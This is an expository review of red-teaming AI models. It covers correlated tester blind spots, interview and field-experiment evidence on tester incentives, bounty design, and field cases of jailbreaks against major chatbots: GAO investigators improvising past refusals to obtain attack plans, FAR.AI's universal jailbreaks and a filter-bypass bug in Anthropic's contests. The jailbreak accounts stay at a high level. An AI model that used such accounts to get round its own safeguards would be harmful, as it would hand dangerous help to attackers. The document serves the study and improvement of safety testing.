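More elaborate versions of the method account for some flaws being harder to find than others, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends one of these. Using more than two testers also helps, because two sets of results cannot show whether the testers find flaws independently. For the same reason, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for counting cases of a disease. But three in-house testers could still all miss the same kind of flaw, and their results would not reveal it.

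*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a system's next output will contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed, rather than the number of flaws that remain. The method produces an upper limit on this probability, which developers can check after every test to decide when to stop testing. The limit is valid only if the test inputs are a random sample of real use, or if the developer can correct for the difference.

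This makes the method better suited to accidents than to attacks. A failure that ordinary users meet once in ten million sessions adds almost nothing to the probability, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it on purpose every day. The method also requires someone to recognise each failure in the sample, and the airline's testers would not have recognised the problem with the vouchers.

### Twenty-seven programs

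Knight and Leveson describe the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

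Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as you would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain the overlap. More than one student forgot that three points can form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

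The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually on a small problem, with no required development method and too little testing. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In his team's own experiment with six programs, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

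Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested independence. A NASA group had tested it with 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group. Knight and Leveson also replied that it was easy to assert that a stricter process would have changed the result, but that nobody had any experimental data to support this.

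Their reply is persuasive, but only on whether the programs failed independently. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI and found 429 shared failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures by two-thirds.

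In such a system, faulty programs can outvote a correct one. A red team does not have this problem, because one tester's working attack demonstrates a flaw even if every colleague missed it. Adding a tester might achieve little, but it should not increase the number of flaws that the team misses.

### From writing programs to finding flaws

Knight and Leveson studied the mistakes of programmers rather than testers, but they thought that someone who designs tests is likely to overlook the same awkward cases as the person who wrote the program. In an earlier study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made programs fail together.

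In-house testers may share blind spots with the engineers who built a model's safeguards, as well as with one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring the overlap with the engineers by dividing a tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by the same tester's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above one means that the tester tends to miss what the builder missed. A developer could try this by asking an outside group to plant flaws in a copy of its model, although the planted flaws would have to be about as hard to find as the real ones.

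Littlewood and Popov's team had data on people searching for flaws, from an experiment with 88 computer science students. Psychologists taught the students the principles of railway signalling and trained half of them to check a program by reading its code and half to test it by running it. Each student then looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated signalling programs. After some exclusions, the data covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers.

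The two groups missed different things. One fault in the second program escaped 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. The table gives the share of faults that a pair would be expected to miss in each program:

| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
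| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best both times, although checkers were better than testers on average. In the first program, it did best even though the covariance was slightly positive. The gains were much smaller than in the invented example, which is a reason not to expect a real outsider to cut misses from 41% to 9%.

The researchers calculated the figures for these pairs from the proportion of students who missed each fault, assuming that two people would search separately. They did not observe any pairs at work. The study used only 16 planted faults, so a different set might have given quite different results.

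All the students had a similar education, so the differences probably came from the method they were told to use. A developer might get some of the benefit of outsiders by giving its own testers different methods, such as having one study the safeguards' design while another attacks the finished product. If several methods work about equally well, then according to the theory it is better to divide the effort evenly among them. Using different methods would not help testers find flaws that can only be found with knowledge nobody on the team has.

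### Four predictions about AI testing

If testers miss many attacks because of limits in how they think, which attacks they miss should depend on their backgrounds. For example, a team of English-speaking programmers should miss attacks in other languages more often than a team of linguists with the same time and access. If testers miss attacks mainly because they lack time, both teams should miss mostly the attacks that are hardest for everyone. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need to record who missed each flaw as well as how many the team missed.

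A second tester who resembles the first should also add little. In the invented example, the second insider finds 9 new flaws and the outsider finds 41. A fair comparison requires outsiders who are about as skilled as the insiders on average, since a brilliant outsider would find many new flaws regardless of background. Testing hours must also be equal, because a team that brings in someone new usually gets more testing time.

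The third prediction, that one tester's returns will fall over time, is easier to check, for instance in bounty programme records. But it is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because nobody can discover the same flaw twice, so returns would fall even without one. If each round of testing had a 50% chance of revealing any given flaw, the tester would find 50 of the 100 flaws in the first round, 25 in the second and about 12 in the third. An insider with the profile in the example would find 50, then nine, then four or five. This sharper drop would suggest that the remaining flaws are much harder for that tester to find. If a different tester then found many of them quickly, they would probably not be hard for everyone to find. A tester who learns from failed attacks might find more in later rounds than either pattern predicts.

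Finally, some findings are likely to get lost between the tester and the developer. The covariance formula leaves this out, because it counts a flaw as found once any tester has seen it. Suppose each finding a tester makes has a one-in-five chance of going no further, because the tester doubts that it matters or a manager closes the entry. The two insiders would still find 59 flaws between them, but the developer would act on only about 54. If an outsider later published one of the other five, it would look as if the in-house testers had never thought of it, although at least one of them had seen it months before.

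## Interviews and field experiments on testers' incentives

A tester who finds a flaw may have reasons to keep quiet about it, and a manager may have reasons to close the report, so a flaw can stay hidden no matter how imaginative the tester is. Two groups of researchers have asked testers about these pressures, and economists ran an experiment in India that measured what happened when auditors' incentives changed.

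For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They recruited people through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others. The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience. Only eight worked in-house at technology companies, and most of the others were university researchers or contractors.

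*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews with practitioners and people who had taken part in red-teaming events, and on the researchers' observations of three public events. Most of the quoted interviews took place in the second half of 2023.

### What testers say about their work

Some testers work from lists that someone else wrote. One man in China checked an AI system that writes comments under social media posts. He and three colleagues each had a different set of keywords, and they discussed only those words. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. In a test like that, a harmful answer passes if it contains none of the listed words. These testers may have been able to imagine other harms,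 but they weren't asked to do so.

Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for companies that do just enough to avoid trouble with a regulator. An engineer at an online shopping company told them that violations were common in the industry, so regulators were unlikely to single her company out. She said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant. She believed the safest company would give its customers a worse product.

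"Organizational resistance" here means a refusal to act on a finding that would be expensive to fix. One tester's team broke into the system behind a weather-forecasting product, paused its sensors, and also made it produce fake disaster warnings. Managers at first thought the warnings might be good publicity. When it became clear that the weakness was in the basic design and that the defenders could not repair it, the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

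Both of these testers worked for outside firms hired to test other organisations' systems, yet they still came under pressure to stop or to lose. An outside tester may think differently from a developer's staff but depend on keeping the client happy.

Late testing adds to the pressure. Eleven participants said that red-teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes took place just before release. Design flaws are most expensive to fix at that point. Testers also tend to have little authority. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

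The third obstacle is closer to a habit of thought. Ren and colleagues call it "organizational inertia", meaning that a team finds few faults because its surroundings discourage it from looking hard. A university researcher told them that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model let that knowledge guide where they look for faults, and so fall into a "defense trap". That would mean testers share the engineers' blind spots, but it is one researcher's opinion, not a record of missed attacks. In another case, a manager told testers not to reuse attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed those. The testers could have checked that assumption by trying the attacks.

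Not every company in the study ignored its testers. When some of the people trying out one team's therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the team contacted them and arranged for a counsellor to help.

### Time, secrecy and silence afterwards

Practitioners elsewhere described some of the same pressures. One woman who trains models told Singh and colleagues that her team did a full red-team exercise only for major releases, because testing every small change would be very expensive and would slow down experiments. This is reasonable if small changes rarely weaken a model's safeguards, but a team can't find out whether that is true if it never tests them.

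Confidentiality agreements, which are meant to keep flaws from the public, also kept some from developers. Developers want these agreements so that they can safely share unfinished models, and most practitioners accepted the need for them. But some contractors who also campaigned on AI safety often chose not to tell the developer about a problem, because they feared that if they reported it, writing about it publicly later would break the agreement.

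Developers rarely told outside consultants what they had done with a finding. One consultant said the developer had mentioned it might use his team's prompts to update its filters, but he never learned whether it did. A tester who hears nothing back does not know which findings mattered, so she has little to guide her next attempt. She may also decide that carefully writing up a doubtful case is not worth the effort.

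One practitioner found lists of harms useful for checking known problems but noticed that people kept returning to the list even when he encouraged them to look beyond it. Other practitioners preferred to leave the instructions open so that testers could judge for themselves what was harmful.

### What interviews cannot show

Neither study can show how common these problems are, because the participants were not a random sample and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Ren and colleagues report the testers' side of the disputes but not their managers'. Their interviews also come from one country, where government lists of forbidden terms influence what companies test.

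Interviews also reveal bad incentives more readily than blind spots, because a tester can describe a boss who told her to stop but not an attack that never occurred to her. Even if the two caused equal numbers of misses, testers would mostly describe bad incentives.

Finally, testers' complaints about an incentive do not show that changing it would help. A company that ignores its testers may also hire inexperienced ones and give them too little time, so they might miss just as many attacks even if it started listening. Finding out requires an experiment that changes the incentives for some testers and not for others. The best experiment of this kind was done in factories.

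### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Among other safeguards, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The three-year limit did little to protect the auditors' independence, because the factory also chose the replacement.

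*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial the researchers ran with the regulator. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and factories all told them that audit reports were unreliable. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

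The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
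- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system. For particulate matter (fine dust and soot), the auditors had reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

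The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditing firms working under both systems at once reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the honesty or skill of particular auditors. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings for particulate matter fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

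About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the factories' emissions. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, most of which remained above the limit.

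The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, but more than 70% of the time when they found pollution more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

The average effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reports, because part of it comes from a few very dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The researchers believe those readings were genuine, since the factories had a record of violations.

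The trial also cannot show which part of the reform caused its effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately. They argue that some parts would be weak alone. For instance, a higher fee without checks might just pay auditors more for the same invented numbers. They also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300.

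The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* lists random assignment and double-checking among the new rules.

### What model testing could copy

A testing firm that wants more work from a developer is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors were. An in-house tester depends on the developer even more, since it pays her salary. Each part of the reform has a possible equivalent:

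| Part of the reform | Equivalent for AI models | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator or industry body picks the testing firm from an approved list | Each new firm has to learn the system and get access to it |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Developers pay into a fund, which pays testers the same whatever they find | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough, so it is hard to set the fee |
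| Repeated readings | A second team reruns and regrades a random sample of test sessions | The sample contains only attacks that the first team tried |
| Pay for accuracy | Testers earn more when their grading matches the second team's | Two teams with the same blind spot will agree |

Repeated readings would be the easiest part to copy, because a developer could start without a new law or its competitors' help. Suppose testers produced ten serious failures in ten different sessions, and managers closed all ten reports or the testers never filed them. If an outside team reran a random 20% of sessions, it would have about an 89% chance of rerunning at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). The team would need the original logs and might have to try each attack several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

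A second team that repeats the first team's attacks will not discover a kind of attack that neither has thought of. In the Gujarat trial, everyone already knew which pollutants to measure and where, and the trial improved the reporting of those measurements. It is therefore good evidence about suppressed findings, but almost no evidence about whether testers will think of new kinds of attack.

Planting flaws would partly fill this gap. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the employee reports it. A developer could do this by weakening a safeguard in a test copy of its model. If testers didn't report the flaw, the developer could check their logs to see whether they had triggered it, which would indicate a reporting problem, or had never triggered it, which would indicate a problem with search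 or coverage.

Random assignment would be harder to introduce, because a developer that disliked a voluntary scheme could leave it, whereas a Gujarat factory that refused an audit risked closure. Changing testers often might also waste effort, since a new team may need weeks to understand a complicated product. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and the same probably applies to model testers.

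Singh and colleagues interviewed a policy expert who proposed paying testers from a mix of government and charitable money. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest. But testers would still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer could favour those who had caused it the least trouble. In Gujarat, by contrast, the factories lost control of both the auditors' pay and the choice of auditor.

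### Bounties and prizes

A tester on a flat fee has no financial reason to hide a flaw, but little reason to put in extra time looking for one. Bounty hunters get paid only if they find a flaw, so bounties can attract a lot of effort from people a developer would never have thought to hire. These people also don't have to worry about embarrassing a colleague.

A contest organiser needs a clear way to decide who has won. In one worldwide contest, people competed to make models print the phrase "I have been PWNED", which anyone could verify. The organisers of the 2023 exercise at DEF CON scored it like a hacking contest and gave participants 21 kinds of failure to look for. Tasks like these suit harms with an agreed definition, such as leaking private information. Judges may disagree about whether a model has treated a political opinion unfairly, so these tasks are less suitable for disputed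 harms of that kind.

Some harms also appear only across many outputs. One person Singh and colleagues interviewed gave the example of an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman. No single picture is a failure, so to claim a bounty, someone would have to submit a large collection and persuade the judges that the proportions were wrong. The same person added that this matters only if people use the model to draw nurses, which a contest cannot establish.

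Paying testers by quantity can also distort their search for attacks. When Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a model, some wrote one request and then changed a word or two each time to finish more tasks and earn more. They gave little thought to whether the attacks were useful. Singh and colleagues connect such shortcuts with low pay. A developer that counted only successful attacks might have mistaken this for productive work.

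A bounty gives testers more reason to look for the flaws it rewards than for others. In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made its ChatGPT agent answer all ten of a set of questions about biology and chemistry that it was meant to refuse. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several different jailbreaks. OpenAI selected the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. These terms made sense for a developer worried about biological weapons, but they offered no reward for finding ways to use the agent for fraud. Majumdar and colleagues criticise the neglect of the systems around a model, which a bounty covering only the model would also encourage.

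Most bounty programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. This encourages hunters to try different methods, provided they can guess what others are doing. Suppose a developer pays $10,000 for each new flaw, and ten hunters all try one method that gives each a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw. At least one will almost certainly find it, but each has only about a 10% chance of being first, so the attempt earns each hunter about $1,000 on average. A method that nobody else is trying, with just a 15% chance of finding a different flaw, would earn $1,500 on average.

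When a single prize goes to the first break of any kind, speed matters more, so a hunter may do better to start with whatever worked last time. Hunters may also stay away if they suspect, usually with no way to check, that the developer already knows about most flaws and will reject their reports as duplicates.

The first-report rule also biases capture-recapture estimates of how many flaws remain. If hunters don't submit flaws that someone else has reported, their reports will overlap less than their findings do, and the estimate will be too high. A small payment for duplicates would help, though hunters might then share their findings and all claim the money.

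A bounty does not reward failed attempts. If nobody claims the prize, the model may be hard to break, or few capable people may have tried. The developer could tell which by paying some participants for their time and asking them to log their attempts. In-house and contracted testers have an advantage here, because their pay does not depend on success and they can spend time recording what did not work.

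### Protection for outsiders

Outsiders who test a public model without an invitation risk having their accounts closed, because developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Singh and colleagues point out that people who test in good faith often lack explicit permission or a "safe harbour", a promise that they will not be punished for testing.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for such a promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They said that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions was deterring useful research, and asked developers to protect good-faith researchers from both. Some companies already gave selected researchers special access, but Longpre's group thought this was a poor substitute, partly because the company chose who got in. The Gujarat factories could likewise choose their own examiners.

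*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a fuller system. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that covered many kinds of flaw and protected the people who reported them. A shared channel would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected, since an attack on one company's model may also work on another's.

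Developers have good reasons for some limits. A researcher who tries to get instructions for a weapon may send the same messages as a criminal. If a company promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be testing, criminals would make that claim too. Publishing an attack can also help people copy it, and developers can't always repair a model as quickly as ordinary software. One expert told Singh and colleagues that AI had no equivalent of a "definitive patch". Once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

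These reasons justify setting conditions on testing better than they justify a general ban. A developer could ask researchers to register first, stay away from other users' data, and report a flaw privately some time before publishing it. Computer security has a similar practice, called coordinated disclosure. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer could limit testing to people whose identity it has checked. It could also state that contractors who report a flaw may still discuss the general problem later, which would address the fear that kept some of them silent.

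Nobody has measured how many flaws go unreported because outsiders fear punishment. But a developer could easily try a safe harbour and compare the number and variety of reports before and after. If the additional reports mostly described flaws the developer already knew about, outsiders had probably not been withholding many new ones out of fear.

### Which misses incentives can reach

Incentives have the best chance of correcting failures of reporting. A bonus for the tester who wrote up the airline model's insults would have achieved nothing, because the product manager closed the entry. The developer would have needed to change the manager's incentives or send the report to someone without a launch date to meet. Gujarat's auditors sent each report to the regulator as well as the factory.

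If a developer knows about a flaw and accepts the risk, more honest testing will not change its decision, but a penalty might. In Gujarat, the factories most likely to face severe penalties cut pollution the most, while the rest changed little. A fine, a lost customer or a regulator's power to delay a release could affect a developer in the same way. If developers release their models whatever the testers find, as in the six exercises Feffer's group surveyed, more accurate reports may change only what developers know.

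Money can help find attacks when testers have made too few attempts. Suppose each of the airline testers' 400 attempts to obtain a stranger's booking had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. They would have had a 33% chance of succeeding at least once, and a bounty that attracted 4,000 independent attempts would raise that to 98%. If the flaw was instead in the testers' blind spot, paying the same six people more would achieve much less, but a bounty might still attract someone who thinks differently.

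Coverage is the hardest to improve with rewards, because someone has to decide in advance what to reward. A bounty for offensive text would have paid nothing to the customer who politely collected vouchers. The developer could reserve part of the prize money for the most serious problem outside its listed categories and let a panel choose the winner. Some hunters would complain that the choice was subjective, but they would have a reason to look for harms the developer had not listed.

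## Field results: what outside testers find, and when rotation helps

Bounties and outside audits are more useful to a developer if outsiders find attacks that its own staff would have missed. Outsiders have broken many models that developers had already tested. But an outsider's success shows a blind spot only if in-house testers looked for the same attack and did not find it. If they never looked, they may have run out of time or been working from a manager's list that left the attack out. If they did find it, the failure came later, in the reporting or in the decision to release.

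How hard each team looked also matters. An outside group has probably outthought the in-house team if it succeeds in an afternoon where an equally well-equipped team failed for months, but not if it spent 4,000 hours and the in-house team had 40. Showing that outsiders thought of something the in-house team couldn't therefore requires the in-house team's aims, hours and failed attempts on the same version of the model. Developers publish their main aims but seldom the rest, so most recorded successes are hard to interpret.

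### Four chatbots in under 12 hours each

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, posed as ordinary customers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with planning attacks. Two of the chatbots produced information for a bombing meant to kill many people, and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

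Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes the method in more detail. The investigators assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random and used accounts that appeared to belong to people who knew little about AI. They planned to stop after 24 working hours if a chatbot had given them nothing feasible. They first tried prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, but these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators succeeded only when they began to improvise, adapting each message to the previous answer.

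The investigators checked the results with help from a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry expert, and visited some of the suggested locations, but they did not verify every step. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions errors the investigators found, such as roads in the wrong place. GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new. The chatbots added speed by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months.

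GAO's findings are weak evidence of a blind spot, because the developers already knew about attacks of this kind. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and neither company said the techniques surprised it.

The failure of the prewritten prompts is more informative, because a developer that checked each new version only against a stored set of published attacks would have seen four chatbots pass. Its testers might have improvised as well as GAO's investigators did, but only if they had been given time and told to do so.

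OpenAI's reply suggests that in-house testers may also miss attacks because they grade answers one at a time. By Brinsa's account, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, or about 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO assessed the conversations as a whole and found that they produced a viable plan. OpenAI and GAO may simply disagree about what ChatGPT should be allowed to say. But if in-house testers also grade each answer separately, they could hold the same conversation as GAO's investigators and record almost no failures. They would then be defining failure too narrowly, as the airline's testers did when they checked only what the model wrote. OpenAI's in-house test records would show whether its testers grade this way.

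### Old attacks on new models

In May 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every harmful request the testers made directly. The testers then tried three simple attacks through DeepSeek's official interface for programmers, and each worked more than 99% of the time. They estimated that the three would take an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes.

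The quickest attack had already been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on the new one without any changes. Finding it took no imagination, so a blind spot is unlikely to explain why it still worked. DeepSeek may not have tried the attack, or it may have known about the weakness and left it unfixed. A ban on reusing published attacks, like the one a manager in China imposed, would lead to this result, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek had such a rule. Leaving the weakness in place is unusually serious here because DeepSeek released the model's weights and cannot repair the copies that others have downloaded.

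Two months later, FAR.AI compared four models under the same conditions. It built a program that combined known jailbreak techniques in new ways, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

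FAR.AI concluded that every weakness it had found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. If two developers can block an attack and two others cannot, the difference probably lies in how much they invested in safeguards. But the program could only recombine known techniques, so it was unlikely to find a weakness of an unknown class. The result explains the misses that FAR.AI detected, but not what else the four developers may have missed.

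Outside testers also miss attacks that other outsiders find. FAR.AI acknowledged that its own search was incomplete. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted FAR.AI's attacks, to help with cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's two contests

Anthropic has published more than most developers about what it was trying to prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checks each request and the other checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. It also used automated attackers to produce more training examples, and its in-house testers found new attacks on early versions.

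Anthropic then invited 405 outsiders, chosen from 800 applicants, to look for a universal jailbreak. The prototype they attacked refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic later reworked the filters, and one new version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In February 2025, as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, it opened a protected model to the public for a week, and someone found a universal jailbreak.

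| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed at least one question |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader |
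| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and another on the borderline |

The filters, the questions and the feedback all changed along with the people, so any of these could explain why the open crowd succeeded where the invited group failed. The difference could also be luck. If both groups had attacked the same system and had the same chance of success, one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the invited group would still have found none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time (e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28).

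Anthropic's staff had certainly looked for universal jailbreaks, since the filters were built to stop them. The techniques that did best in the public challenge belonged to broad families that bounty participants had already tried. So the in-house testers missed attacks that were within their threat model. In a week, the challenge's 339 participants did about as much work as one full-time tester would do in two years, and none of them cleared all eight questions until the sixth day. Without knowing how many hours the in-house testers spent, nobody can say whether they had a blind spot or too little time.

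The bounty also exposed a flaw that Anthropic had apparently not expected. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the filters had worked. A bug in the surrounding software had let participants keep receiving a short stretch of text after the filter flagged it as harmful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teams should test the surrounding software as well as the filters. This case may be closer to a blind spot than the universal jailbreak was, since people who have built a filter naturally concentrate on whether it recognises harm. Again, though, the published account does not mention whether anyone in-house had tested that part of the system.

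Many participants did best by exploiting the grading. Some submitted very long answers that earned points by touching on many topics but were not especially useful to a criminal. An attacker not competing for a prize would have no reason to do this, so the number of successful reports overstates the danger.

Even this varied group of outsiders tended to fail on the same questions. More than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the ten questions, but only four contained answers to the hardest. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern in computer programs, and it means that adding testers helps less than their number suggests.

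### A disputed find

By 2026, Anthropic had newer filters and reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for them. In June it released Claude Fable 5, and Amazon researchers found a jailbreak shortly afterwards. CybersecAsia reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, which led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought it back with an updated filter that it said blocked the attack more than 99% of the time.

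Some security specialists denied that there had been a flaw at all, so the quick success after thousands of hours of testing may not be strong evidence of a blind spot. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted one argument that "the prompts worked because they were defensive requests". On this view, Fable had helped to find and fix software weaknesses, as a security engineer would want, and Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing programs.

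Fable's filters deliberately allowed legitimate help in some cases. If in-house testers had seen similar answers and classed them as legitimate help, they had not missed anything. The dispute was then about how much risk to accept, which a more imaginative tester would not have settled.

### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

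Each company designed its tests while working on its own models, which may have made the tests more likely to find fault with the other's. That does not fully explain the results, because Anthropic's tests rated o3 at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall. But the companies did not compare the results with a full record of what the owner's testers had already found, so the owner may have already known about some weaknesses that were new to the outside testers.

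The exchange also changed less than a full move to outside testing would. Testers at a rival developer have less reason to protect the product because they work for a different employer, but their training and daily work are probably much like the in-house testers'. In the probability model from the 1980s, they may resemble a second insider more than an outsider. A developer would learn more from such an exchange if it recorded which of the visitors' findings it already had on file.

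### How long government testers take

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists need to break a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of its red team reported that the time had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models within six months (Davies, 2025). UKTN (2025) reported the same roughly 40-fold increase from the institute's survey of trends. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

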